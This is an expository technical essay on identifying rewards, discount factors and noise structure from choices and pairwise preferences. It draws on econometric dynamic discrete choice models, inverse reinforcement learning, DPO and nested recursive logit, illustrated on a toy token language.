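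Magnac and Thesmar also found that the difference in value between two plans can be identified from the data without any assumption about the reference action's utility. One plan is to take some action now and the reference action next period, and the other is to take the reference action both times. Choices after that are optimal in either case. In the toy language, with b as the reference token, the plans are the responses ab and bb. The log odds of opening with a instead of b are −0.43. Adding the log-probability of b after a (−0.69) and subtracting that of b after b (−2.13) gives 1, apart from rounding. This is the return of ab minus the return of bb, so the identified quantity is again a difference between whole paths.

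### The log-probability as a reward

Rawat and Rust warn about one solution that always fits. Let the estimated reward for each action be the log of its choice probability, log π(a | s). The soft value of every state is then log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, so the future adds nothing and the model predicts probabilities of exp(log π(a | s)), which are exactly the observed ones. This works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance. Yet the estimate differs from the true reward:

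log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + gamma·E[V(s′)] − V(s).

It is the true reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The table gives rounded figures for the toy language.

| Prefix | Next token | True reward | Value of next prefix | Value of current prefix | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt) | a | 1 | 0.69 | 2.63 | −0.93 |
| (prompt) | b | 0 | 2.13 | 2.63 | −0.50 |
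| a | a | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| a | b | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| b | a | 2 | 0 | 2.13 | −0.13 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 2.13 | −2.13 |

At the prompt, b now looks like the better token, although a has the higher true reward. The second token of ba earns the whole return of 2, but its log-probability is −0.13 because the writer already expected most of that reward by then. If one token were so good that the writer nearly always picked it, its log-probability would be close to zero however large its reward.

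The log-probability is the soft version of the advantage. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses it to compare policies without identifying the reward. Calling it the reward is a mistake that testing on new choices from the same decision maker would not expose, because it predicts those choices as well as the true reward does.

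Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a more elaborate method, can arrive at the same quantity. It trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from an imitator's and derives a reward from the classifier's score. Kang shows that when transitions are deterministic and training reaches its ideal end point, this score equals the expert's log π(a | s). The observed choice frequencies already contain that information, and separating the score into a reward and a potential requires further restrictions.

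### Unobserved tastes or a preference for randomness

Machine-learning researchers reached the same equations by another route. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and its maximum-entropy version has no private shocks. The decision maker randomizes deliberately, and in each state receives a bonus equal to the entropy of the choice probabilities,

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

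The bonus H(q) is zero when one action is chosen with certainty and largest when all actions are equally likely. In a given state, the decision maker selects probabilities qₐ that maximize Σₐ qₐ·Q(s, a) + H(q). Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives log qₐ = Q(s, a) + constant. This is the logit formula, and substituting it into the objective gives a value of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, present the two models side by side and treat estimating them as a single problem.

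The entropy bonus corresponds to the average shock of the chosen actions in Rust's model. People take an unlikely action only when its shock is large, and with Gumbel shocks the average shock of a chosen action is −log π(a | s). In the toy language, a writer who has opened with b continues with a in 88% of cases, with an average shock of 0.13, and with b in 12%, with an average shock of 2.13. The average over both cases is 0.37, which is the entropy of an 88/12 split. Adding the average reward of 1.76 gives 2.13, the soft value of the prefix b.

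Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who developed the approach from 2008 onwards, had a more cautious motive for using entropy. Many policies can match the averages in a set of demonstrations, and they chose the most random of these because it assumes the least beyond the data. The randomness represents the analyst's ignorance, and the people being modelled need not enjoy it. Rawat and Rust report that the method predicted nearly 80% of held-out taxi routes in Pittsburgh.

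The shock model and the entropy model imply the same probability for every sequence, so, as Kang points out, we cannot tell them apart from records of states and actions. They also have the same identification problem. Kang and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers rediscovered Magnac and Thesmar's condition for the maximum-entropy model in 2021, nearly twenty years later. The scale of the rewards is unknown in both models. Van der Laan and colleagues set the weight on entropy to 1 because it cannot be separated from the size of the rewards using behaviour alone, just as Rust fixed the variance of the shocks.

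Whether a change makes someone better off depends on how we interpret the randomness in their choices. Suppose an editor makes the writer always put *a* after *b*, which raises the average reward for that token from 1.76 to 2. If the randomness was error, the writer gains 0.24. If it came from private tastes, or if the writer values variety, the writer's total value falls from 2.13 to 2. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own choices. For a language model, private tastes are a poor explanation, because the randomness comes from a sampling routine that has no extra information about the text.

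Private tastes also tend to last. Someone who likes formal prose at the fifth word will still like it at the fiftieth, but under conditional independence each shock is a new draw. Magnac and Thesmar show that allowing for persistent tastes leaves even more unidentified, unless the analyst adds assumptions.

Treating the randomness as error can also change the equations, because the analyst has to decide whether the person anticipates later errors. Rawat and Rust describe a Bayesian method from 2007 that uses the logit formula but computes long-run values as if all later choices were perfect. With the toy rewards, a writer who chose this way would open with b 73% of the time, compared with 61% in Rust's model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Yang and Wang (2023) assume the person expects later choices to be noisy but gets no benefit from the noise, which gives 68%. An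 analyst who used the wrong version would infer the wrong rewards even with unlimited data and the right normalization.

### Writers and annotators

On a token tree without discounting, step-by-step choices and comparisons of whole responses are closely related. The log-probability of each token is its reward plus the value of the next prefix minus the value of the current one. Summed along a response, the values cancel in the same way as potentials do, which leaves

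log P(response) = G − V(prompt),

where G is the return. The log odds that the writer produces one response instead of another therefore equal the difference in their returns. A Bradley-Terry judge with the same rewards would prefer the first response with the same log odds. Unlimited records of the writer's choices thus contain the same information as unlimited verdicts from the judge. The record of every decision looked richer, but it says nothing more about the reward of each token.

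The match fails when the writer discounts. With a discount factor of 0.5, aa and ba both have a return of 1, so a judge who discounts in the same way is indifferent between them, but the writer produces ba about a third more often than aa. The unit of noise may also differ between the two kinds of data, because noise enters a writer's choices at every token but a judge's verdict only once.

A more basic difference is that annotators judge finished text and choose none of its tokens, so their verdicts do not involve the soft value of an unfinished response or conditional independence across tokens. Applying the Hotz-Miller inversion to a model trained on such verdicts gives the long-run values that would make the model's own behaviour optimal. These reflect the annotators' values only to the extent that training transferred them to the model.

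The phrase "human feedback" can hide this difference. Li and colleagues use it in their title, but their data are sequences of states and the action a person chose in each. Their method estimates the choice probabilities and long-run values at each step, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to obtain the reward. Choices don't determine the levels of the long-run values, so they also have to assume that one action has a long-run value of zero in every state. This setting suits records of a driver or a doctor much better than records of an annotator.

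Even with the right kind of data, Li and colleagues' error guarantee is of no practical use for long responses. Their bound on the squared error of the long-run values includes a factor of e^(2H), where H is the number of steps. For a 400-token response, this factor is about 10^347, although actual errors could be far smaller than the bound.

The closest thing to Zurcher's diary in language-model training is probably the set of example answers that people write for fine-tuning. These people chose the words themselves, even if they went back and revised some. Rust could group thousands of bus-months into 90 mileage intervals and count how often Zurcher replaced an engine in each. But in a collection of texts, almost every prefix longer than a few dozen tokens occurs only once, so the choice probabilities have to come from a model that generalizes across prefixes. The model's errors carry over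 into any long-run values that an analyst computes from those probabilities.

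## Why the discount factor is not identified

Rust used a discount factor of 0.9999 a month to estimate Zurcher's costs. He had to choose this value himself because he could not estimate it from the maintenance records. Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, and Magnac and Thesmar proved non-identification results for rewards that also cover the discount factor. For any discount factor an analyst assumes, some set of rewards reproduces the observed choices perfectly.

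### Any discount factor fits the choices

The proof constructs those rewards. The writer in the toy language opens with b 61% of the time, picks either token equally often after a, and picks a after b 88% of the time. To construct rewards for this writer, the analyst first picks any value of gamma, then an anchor action, whose reward the analyst assumes in every state and measures the other rewards against. Here the anchor is b, with a reward of 0.

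Nothing follows the last token, so its log odds equal the difference in rewards. The reward for a is therefore 0 after a and 2 after b, and the soft values of the two prefixes are V(a) = 0.69 and V(b) = 2.13. At the prompt, the log odds of a against b are −0.43, so the reward r for opening with a must satisfy

−0.43 = r + gamma·(0.69 − 2.13).

This gives r = −0.43 + 1.43·gamma, which has a solution for every gamma.

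| Gamma | Reward for opening with a | Predicted share of a openings if an editor bans a after b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 65% |
| 0 | −0.43 | 39% |

All three rows fit the writer's existing choices exactly. The last row describes a writer who never looks ahead and likes b as an opening. Magnac and Thesmar credit this special case to Charles Manski, who showed in 1993 that any forward-looking model of this kind has a static counterpart that predicts the same choices.

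The rows predict different choices once the rules change. If an editor bans a after b, removing the best continuation of b, a patient writer then mostly opens with a, while a writer with a gamma of 0 opens as before. Even the sign of the reward for opening with a depends on gamma, and it is negative whenever gamma is below about 0.30.

The construction also works in a problem with no last period, such as the bus fleet, where the analyst can't start from the end. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first calculate the long-run value of choosing the anchor now and choosing optimally afterwards. They then use the observed log odds to get the values of the other actions, and subtract the discounted future value from each action's value to get its reward. This gives exactly one set of rewards for each gamma below 1.

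An unknown discount factor thus adds one free number to those from the potentials. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) count the equations and find that a model with S states needs at least S + 1 further restrictions. The bus problem has 90 mileage intervals, so it needs at least 91.

Hao and colleagues report that most applied studies fix the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. Studies that estimate it often find lower values, so the usual choice may overstate how patient people are.

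### Exclusion restrictions

To learn how patient people are, an analyst needs two situations that offer the same reward now but lead to different futures. If people choose differently in the two, the different futures must be the reason. Abbring and Daljord give the example of petrol stations that award points for each purchase and a prize at a certain total. A tank of petrol is worth the same however many points a driver has, but a driver with more points is closer to the prize. Drivers in the study they cite bought more often as their points grew, which suggests that they discounted a distant prize more than a near one.

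The assumption that the current reward is the same in both situations is called an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord turn it into an equation for the discount factor. Let L(s) be the log odds of some action a against the anchor in state s. If the anchor's reward is 0, then

L(s) = r(s, a) + gamma·(E[V(s′) | a] − E[V(s′) | anchor]).

The soft values on the right are unknown, but the formula for choice probabilities gives

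V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + Q(s, anchor).

The first term comes from the data. The second is gamma times the expected value of the next state, since the anchor earns no immediate reward. If the analyst applies the same formula to that state and each one after it, every soft value becomes a discounted sum of observed log-probabilities in the states that someone would pass through by repeatedly choosing the anchor.

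Now suppose that r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a). Subtracting the equation for s₂ from the one for s₁ removes the rewards and leaves

L(s₁) − L(s₂) = D₁·gamma + D₂·gamma² + D₃·gamma³ + …,

where the analyst can compute every D from observed choices and transitions. Gamma is the only unknown.

Abbring and Daljord apply this to a simplified model of women's decisions to work. Work has the same immediate utility for novices as for women with some experience, but an experienced woman who works may soon qualify for a higher wage, and one who stays at home may lose her skills. In the model, 44% of novices and 56% of those with some experience work, a gap of 0.49 in log odds. D₁ is about 0.25, so if only the next period mattered, gamma would have to be about 2. With the later periods included, the only solution is a gamma of 0.80, the value Abbring and Daljord used to generate the choices.

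Other cases have more than one solution. In another of their examples, with three states and two actions, a gap of 0.04 in log odds is consistent with a discount factor of either 0.34 or 0.95. The size of the difference between the two futures depends on the discount factor, so strong concern for a small difference can look the same as weak concern for a large one. A reward ten periods away keeps 60% of its value at a discount factor of 0.95 and about 0.002% at 0.34.

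Abbring and Daljord prove that, if the data contain some relevant variation, the equation has only finitely many solutions outside any small neighbourhood of 1. There are fewer when different choices soon lead back to the same state. Replacing a bus engine always resets the mileage to zero, so the equation for Zurcher has only the D₁ term and at most one solution. But the equation holds only if a bus costs the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord admit is questionable.

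Magnac and Thesmar had proposed an exclusion restriction that always gives an equation this simple. It assumes that the difference in value between taking an action followed by the anchor and taking the anchor twice is the same in two states. Abbring and Daljord object that this difference already includes part of the future, so it is hard to think of a real situation that would keep it fixed while changing the rest. It is much easier to judge whether a tank of petrol is equally useful to two drivers.

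### Exclusion restrictions on a token tree

Text has no equivalent of a new engine, because two different prefixes never lead to the same state, but its last token offers another way to find gamma from a writer's choices. If rewards don't depend on position, the last choice reveals them, because no tokens follow it. The choice before it then reveals how much the writer cares about what follows. Abbring and Daljord prove that when such a restriction equates a reward at step t with one at the same or a later step, at most T − t discount factors fit, where T is the number of steps. For the first token of a 400-token response, the limit is 399, although the actual number may be far smaller.

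The toy language, whose true gamma is 1, shows how a false restriction can mislead. Suppose an analyst wrongly assumes that a has the same reward at the prompt as after a, where its reward is 0. The equation becomes −0.43 + 1.43·gamma = 0, and the analyst concludes that gamma is 0.30. Nothing in the data shows that this is wrong. If the analyst instead assumes that a has the same reward at the prompt as after b, where its reward is 2, gamma comes out at 1.70. An analyst who rules out values above 1 would then know that something in the model is wrong. Abbring and Daljord note more generally that data can sometimes reject an exclusion restriction, but that a false one may also pass and produce a wrong answer.

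### Shape restrictions and missing options

Economic theory often supports claims weaker than equality between payoffs, such as that a farmer should not earn less from corn when the corn market improves. Hao and colleagues show that such claims also restrict the discount factor, gamma. Assuming that a payoff rises with some variable, or rises at a decreasing rate, gives inequalities that gamma must satisfy, while an assumption such as constant returns to scale gives equations. With enough restrictions, the analyst doesn't need to assume the reward of an anchor action.

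Hao and colleagues applied this method to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that payoffs rise with market profitability. For a group of fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, this assumption bounds the annual discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, entirely below the range that most studies assume.

A stronger assumption is that rewards follow a formula with a few unknown coefficients. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) show that this can identify the discount factor without an exclusion restriction. The answer then depends on whether the formula is right, as with Rust's straight-line operating costs, and on the distribution of the private shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that if the analyst knows almost nothing about this distribution, every discount factor between 0 and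 1 again fits.

In *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy (2020) look for information in the order of choices. Standard models use the order only to estimate how states change. Otherwise, if someone chooses tea in one state and coffee in another, it doesn't matter which came first. Schiraldi and Levy consider people whose options are sometimes unavailable, with a probability that depends on their earlier choices.

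Suppose a canteen often has no fish for anyone who ate it on the previous two days. When fish is available, it tastes the same whether or not the diner ate it yesterday. But a diner who ate it yesterday and chooses it again today may find none tomorrow. If such diners choose fish less often than others do, the difference shows that they care about tomorrow. Yesterday's meal plays the same role here as the petrol driver's points.

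Schiraldi and Levy prove that, under their other assumptions, the discount factor is identified if and only if the menu depends on two or more past choices. If tomorrow's menu depended only on today's meal, the future value of today's meal would not depend on yesterday's. An analyst could then add that future value to the meal's current reward, set the discount factor to 0 and fit the data equally well. Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, also uses restrictions on the available choices.

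### Present bias

A single discount factor may be the wrong description of how people treat the future. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. With a constant discount factor, the extra day should matter equally in both cases. Economists often describe this reversal with a second number, a present-bias factor κ (usually written β), which reduces the weight of everything after the present. The weights on successive periods are then

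1, κ·gamma, κ·gamma², κ·gamma³, ….

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies people who know they will be present-biased in the future and plan accordingly. It proves by backward induction that any pair of values for κ and gamma can fit the choices with suitable rewards. Two exclusion restrictions give two equations, which usually leave a finite number of pairs.

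Abbring and colleagues' three-period example shows why κ and gamma are hard to separate. In the second period, only one period remains, and it has a weight of κ·gamma, so second-period choices can identify the product but neither factor alone. In the first period, the person also looks two periods ahead, where the weight is κ·gamma². In simulations, the researchers can estimate the product precisely but each factor only poorly, because the two factors are nearly interchangeable in the equations. They suggest using more direct evidence of the reversal, such as whether people will restrict their own future options to avoid temptation.

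*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) proves that a finite-horizon model can give a single value for each discount factor if rewards do not change over time, and it reports good results in simulations. The proof again assumes that people correctly foresee their own bias. If they don't, their choices depend on mistaken expectations about what they will do later, and the data do not record those expectations.

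### Discounting in comparisons of whole responses

The discount factor enters a judge's verdict more simply than a writer's choice. The judge compares returns, and the return of a response is

G = r₀ + gamma·r₁ + gamma²·r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward of the first token. A verdict depends only on the products gamma^t·r_t. To replace gamma with any other positive value gamma′, an analyst can multiply the reward at position t by (gamma/gamma′)^t. Every product stays the same, so every return and every preference probability does too. If rewards may depend on position, comparisons of whole responses therefore say nothing about gamma. On a full token tree they always may, because each prefix has a fixed length and its own rewards.

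Preferences rule out only a gamma of exactly 0, which would remove every token after the first from the return. If a judge prefers one of two responses with the same first token, that preference has to come from the later tokens. A gamma of 0 was possible for a writer's choices because the reward for the first choice can include the value of what follows.

In a hypothetical example, each response has three tokens, and each token is either filler worth 0 or a valued token worth 1. Judges compare a response containing one valued token with a response of only filler. If the valued token comes first, it raises the log odds that judges prefer its response by 1, so they choose that response 73% of the time. If it comes third, it raises the log odds by 0.81, so they choose that response 69% of the time.

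If the token has the same reward in every position, then gamma² = 0.81, so gamma = 0.9. This assumption is an exclusion restriction, in which position plays the same role as the petrol driver's points. Without it, other combinations of gamma and rewards fit just as well. The table includes the second position, where a gamma of 0.9 predicts a benefit of 0.90.

| Gamma | Reward in first position | Reward in second position | Reward in third position |
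|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.80 | 3.24 |

All three rows imply the same benefits of 1, 0.90 and 0.81. In the first, the judge discounts. In the second, the judge does not discount but finds the token less useful later. In the third, the judge discounts heavily but likes the token more the later it comes.

Data from the second position can partly test the first row. If the benefit there were 0.6, no constant gamma with position-free rewards would fit. But a benefit of 0.90 would support the second row as much as the first.

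The choice of comparison also matters, even when rewards are position-free. Suppose an analyst already knows that the token is worth 1 in first position and compares a response that has it second with one that has it third. The log odds are gamma − gamma², which is 0.09 when gamma is either 0.1 or 0.9, so they don't distinguish the two values. The comparison with pure filler avoids this problem because its log odds, gamma², rise steadily as gamma grows.

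Estimates from finite data also have sampling error. An analyst would need roughly 1,100 verdicts on each of the two comparisons with filler to separate a benefit of 0.81 from one of 1 by two standard errors.

Position-free rewards may be implausible, because a token's position often changes what it does. A greeting is useful at the start of a letter and odd in the middle, and a final figure may be worth more after the working that supports it. Restrictions that give the same reward to tokens with shared features can help identify more than the discount factor, but here they would have to hold across positions.

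### What a discount would mean to a reader

A discount factor has a clear meaning for a planner such as Zurcher, because money next year is worth less than money now and the planner may not be around to receive it. Schiraldi and Levy note that in studies of health, the discount factor naturally varies with the chance of dying. A planner also gives up something now to get something later, so patience directly affects behaviour.

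A person who judges finished text has both responses available at once and loses nothing by waiting for the last word. Ordinary impatience is far too weak to matter, since someone who discounts by 5% a year would discount the end of a two-minute read by about two parts in ten million. But a gamma of 0.9 per token would put 99% of the total weight on the first 44 tokens, so the end of a 400-token answer would count for almost nothing, even if it contained the result the reader had asked for.

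A gamma below 1 could still describe attention. If a reader has a 10% chance of giving up after each token, they reach the third token 81% of the time. This resembles a gamma of 0.9, but the predicted preferences differ slightly. A reader who gives up before the valued token has seen only filler and must guess, so readers overall choose the response with the valued token third 68.7% of the time, whereas discounting predicts 69.2%. The weights also need not fall by a constant ratio. A reader might skim the middle and study the ending, which would give some later tokens more weight than earlier ones.

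A per-token discount also depends on the tokenizer. If a new tokenizer splits every word into two tokens, a gamma of 0.9 per token becomes 0.81 per word, even though the text and the reader are the same. Economists can convert a monthly rate into a yearly one, but tokens have no such conversion because they have no fixed duration. A reader may take in a common phrase at a glance and stop for several seconds at a single number.

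### Discount factors in preference optimization

Standard DPO uses a discount factor gamma of 1, so it adds per-token rewards with equal weight. Each token's reward is beta times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The value of gamma follows from how Rafailov and colleagues set up the method, and they did not estimate it from the preference data.

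*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives later tokens less weight by multiplying their log-ratios by increasing powers of a gamma below 1. Gamma is again a chosen training setting, judged by how well the trained models perform. Better benchmark scores are evidence that the setting helps training, but they don't measure how annotators weigh early and late words.

The verdicts cannot identify gamma, at least for a model flexible enough to assign any next-token probabilities, because for every positive gamma exactly one such model reproduces all the preference probabilities. We can find that model by working backward from the last token. There, the log-ratios of two alternatives must differ by their difference in return divided by beta·gamma^t, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes their level. The rest of the return passes to the previous token,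 and the same calculation repeats back to the prompt.

These models fit the same preferences but generate different text. Take two 100-token responses that differ only in the last token, and let gamma be 0.98. The last token then has a weight of 0.98⁹⁹, or about 0.135, so its log-ratio difference must be 7.4 times as large as under standard DPO to account for the same preference. At a perfect fit, discounting therefore moves the probabilities of late tokens further from those of the reference model. But training usually stops well short of a perfect fit, and the smaller weight makes the updates to late tokens smaller, so in practice their probabilities may change less. The effect of gamma on the finished model depends on how long training runs.

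Making gamma a trainable parameter would not identify it, because with a fully flexible model and unlimited data, the best achievable loss would be the same for every positive gamma. A real network is less flexible, so training would probably settle on a particular value, but that value would partly reflect which patterns the network learns most easily.

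## Nested choice models and shared prefixes

A discount factor changes how much each token's reward counts. Econometricians also change their assumptions about the noise, mostly because a person who likes one alternative tends to like similar ones. Many responses to a prompt share a long opening, so a model that accounts for this similarity might seem able to show where in a response the reward lies. The best-developed models of this kind describe how drivers choose routes.

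A driver picks one road after another until the trip ends, much as a writer picks tokens. Treating whole routes as the alternatives requires listing them, which is impossible for a city. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, avoid the list with the recursive logit, a model in which the driver chooses one link of the network at a time, taking into account the soft value of continuing from its end. They show that this model is equivalent to a single logit over all complete routes, of which there are infinitely many if routes can contain loops.

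On a token tree, the proof takes one step from the earlier result that a writer who does not discount produces a response with log-probability G − V(prompt). The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so exp V(prompt) must equal the sum of exp(G) over all of them, and therefore

P(y) = exp G(y) / Σ_y′ exp G(y′).

In the toy language, the exponentials of the four returns add up to 13.83. The response ba has a return of 2, so its probability is 7.39/13.83, or 53%. Multiplying the 61% chance of opening with b by the 88% chance of a after b gives the same figure, apart from rounding.

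The two descriptions also have the same number of free quantities. With K tokens in the vocabulary and T tokens in each response, there are K^T − 1 free numbers in the next-token probabilities and K^T − 1 independent contrasts between returns. A full set of next-token probabilities can therefore encode any set of return contrasts, but it has no free numbers left to encode how each return divides among the tokens.

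The recursive form still has a practical advantage, because it can be fitted without listing the alternatives. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, simulated drivers on a small network with 15 routes, where the true effect of travel time on utility was −2. They fitted a whole-route logit that listed only five routes, plus whichever one the driver took. The fitting procedure did not converge and returned an effect of +3.35, which would mean that drivers prefer longer trips. The recursive logit gave −2.15. The same problem arises with example answers written for fine-tuning, because nobody can list everything else the writer might have written. It doesn't arise with pairwise verdicts, because the analyst knows which two responses the annotator saw.

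### Near-duplicate responses

In any logit, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For whole responses, this follows because dividing P(y₁) by P(y₂) leaves only exp(G₁ − G₂). Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues note in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that the logit is the only random utility model with this property.

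The standard counterexample comes from transport, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists among the first uses of such models. In the version that Bierlaire teaches, a car and a bus take equally long, so a logit gives each a probability of 1/2. If the analyst counts red and blue buses as separate alternatives, the car's probability drops to 1/3, although the journey has not changed.

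The red bus/blue bus problem is common in text because almost any sentence has paraphrases. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet in *RLHF and IIA*. If half of people prefer dogs, adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" should leave the probability of "dog" at 1/2, but a logit with equal rewards lowers it to 1/3.

They also show that this can reverse what a reward model learns. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be short, while GPT-4's tended to be more informative. When the reward model was trained on pairs and a large majority preferred the GPT-4 answers, it correctly scored those higher. When it was trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's.

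Suppose, for example, that 70% of annotators want the informative style and don't care which informative answer they get. If they see three informative answers and one short one, they split evenly among the three, so each informative answer gets about 23% of the choices and the short answer gets the other 30%. A logit model therefore assigns the short answer a higher reward, even though most annotators prefer the informative style. With this set of answers, the error occurs whenever that majority is smaller than 75%.

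Robotics researchers ran into the same problem when they inferred rewards from human movements. *LESS is More* (2020) describes two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two paths much like the one on the right lowers the predicted chance of going left from 1/2 to 1/4. The paper proposes a model that corrects for similar paths, and finds that it makes inference from demonstrations on a robot arm more robust.

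### Nested logit

Econometricians usually remedy this with the nested logit, which groups similar alternatives into nests. The random terms within a nest are correlated, so someone who likes one member more than the analyst expected will probably like the other members more too. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets this correlation at 1 − λ². At λ = 1 the model is a plain logit, and as λ approaches 0 the random terms within a nest become identical.

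Let U be an alternative's utility without its random term, which for a response is its return. Within a nest, each member's probability is proportional to exp(U/λ). The nest as a whole enters the choice between nests with a utility of

λ · log Σ exp(U/λ),

where the sum runs over its members. If "cat" and "feline" form a nest and all three answers have a utility of 0, "dog" has a probability of 33% when λ is 1 and 41% when λ is 0.5. It approaches 50% as λ approaches 0.

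Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, extend this idea to sequences by giving the noise its own scale at each link of a road network. On a token tree, each prefix s has a scale μ_s, and the equations become

V(s) = μ_s · log Σ_v exp((r(s, v) + V(sv)) / μ_s)

π(v | s) = exp((r(s, v) + V(sv) − V(s)) / μ_s).

When the scale is small, noise has little influence on the next choice. Mai and colleagues find that the model reproduces the nested logit when every route belongs to exactly one nest. Token trees always have this structure, with smaller nests inside larger ones, because once two responses diverge, they never rejoin. If the scales decrease along the tree, responses that share a longer opening have more strongly correlated random terms. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*,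 consider decreasing scales plausible for travellers, who may become more certain as they approach their destination.

The nested model changes how choices shift when an option is removed. One of Mai and colleagues' examples has six routes on two branches. Removing the route that 54% of drivers take raises the share of each remaining route on its branch by 151% and of each route on the other branch by 93%. A plain logit would raise all five shares by the same percentage. On 1,832 real car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, the nested model fitted significantly better than the plain one and predicted trips held out of the estimation better.

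Mai and colleagues could not estimate a separate scale for each of the network's 7,459 links, so they made the scale depend on a few attributes, such as the number of roads leading out of a link. Anyone fitting the model to text would need a similar rule, because most prefixes occur only once. Computing time is another obstacle. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that in a study of cyclists' routes, the plain recursive logit took one hour to estimate and the nested one took 336 hours. Fosgerau (2025) writes in *Route choice models* that most large-scale applied models of route choice are still plain logits.

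### Why nesting does not locate rewards

In the plain recursive logit, the values of intermediate prefixes cancel when we multiply the probabilities along a response. With unequal scales they don't cancel, because each step divides them by a different number. These values measure what is still to come at each point, so they might seem to let us separate early rewards from late ones.

Potential shaping rules this out. Replace r(s, v) with r(s, v) + Φ(sv) − Φ(s), where Φ is zero for finished responses, and suppose that the new value of every prefix one token longer than s is V(sv) − Φ(sv). The new value of s is then

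V′(s) = μ_s · log Σ_v exp((r(s, v) + Φ(sv) − Φ(s) + V(sv) − Φ(sv)) / μ_s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

The supposition holds for finished responses, whose values and potentials are all zero, so working backward proves it for the whole tree. The numerator in the formula for π(v | s) becomes

r(s, v) + Φ(sv) − Φ(s) + V(sv) − Φ(sv) − V(s) + Φ(s) = r(s, v) + V(sv) − V(s).

The potentials cancel before the division by μ_s, so every choice probability stays the same whatever the scales are.

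A change of variable makes the reason clearer. Let W(s) be the total reward collected on the way to s plus the value V(s) of continuing. For a finished response, W is simply the return. For any other prefix, the equations above become

W(s) = μ_s · log Σ_v exp(W(sv) / μ_s)

π(v | s) = exp((W(sv) − W(s)) / μ_s).

Per-token rewards no longer appear. The returns and the scales determine every probability in the model, regardless of how each return divides among its tokens.

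As a check, let the scale in the toy language be 1 at the prompt and 0.5 after the first token. With the original rewards, opening with a is worth 1.35 and opening with b is worth 2.01, so the writer opens with b 66% of the time, compared with 61% under equal scales. With the shaped rewards that give 7 for opening with b and then −6 or −8, the two openings are worth 0.35 and 1.01. The difference is still 0.66, so the writer still opens with b 66% of the time.

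Nesting in fact makes a writer's choices less informative. Rearranging the formula for π and adding up along a response gives

G(y) = V(prompt) + Σ μ_s · log π(v | s).

An analyst can choose any positive scales and find returns that reproduce the writer's behaviour exactly. For example, if the writer picks a after b 88% of the time, the return of ba exceeds that of bb by 2 when the scale at b is 1, but by 1 when the scale is 0.5. The writer's choices identified the differences between returns when the scales were equal, but when the scales are unknown, identifying even those differences requires a further restriction, such as Mai and colleagues' rule for the scales.

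### Recovering the noise from comparisons

A judge's comparisons can reveal the scale λ because the judge sees pairs from the same nest and pairs from different nests. In a two-level nested logit, if both responses come from the same nest, the judge chooses only within that nest, and the log odds are (U₁ − U₂)/λ. If they come from different nests, each nest has only one available response, so its utility is λ · log exp(U/λ) = U, and the log odds are U₁ − U₂.

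Suppose y₁ and y₂ share a long opening and form a nest, while y₃ starts differently. The returns of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 2, 1 and 0, and λ is 0.5.

| Pair | Difference in returns | Log odds | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ (same nest) | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| y₁ and y₃ | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| y₂ and y₃ | 1 | 1 | 73% |

An analyst who knows the nests can calculate λ from the log odds. The comparisons with y₃ give returns of 2 for y₁ and 1 for y₂, a difference of 1. When judges compare y₁ and y₂ directly, the log odds are 2. Dividing the difference in returns by these log odds gives λ = 1/2.

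No plain Bradley-Terry model fits these three figures, because it would require the log odds for y₁ against y₃ to be 2 + 1 = 3. Changing the link function does not help, because judges prefer y₁ to y₂ as often as they prefer y₁ to y₃. Any model whose link depends only on the difference in returns would therefore have to give y₂ and y₃ the same return, yet 73% of judges prefer y₂ to y₃.

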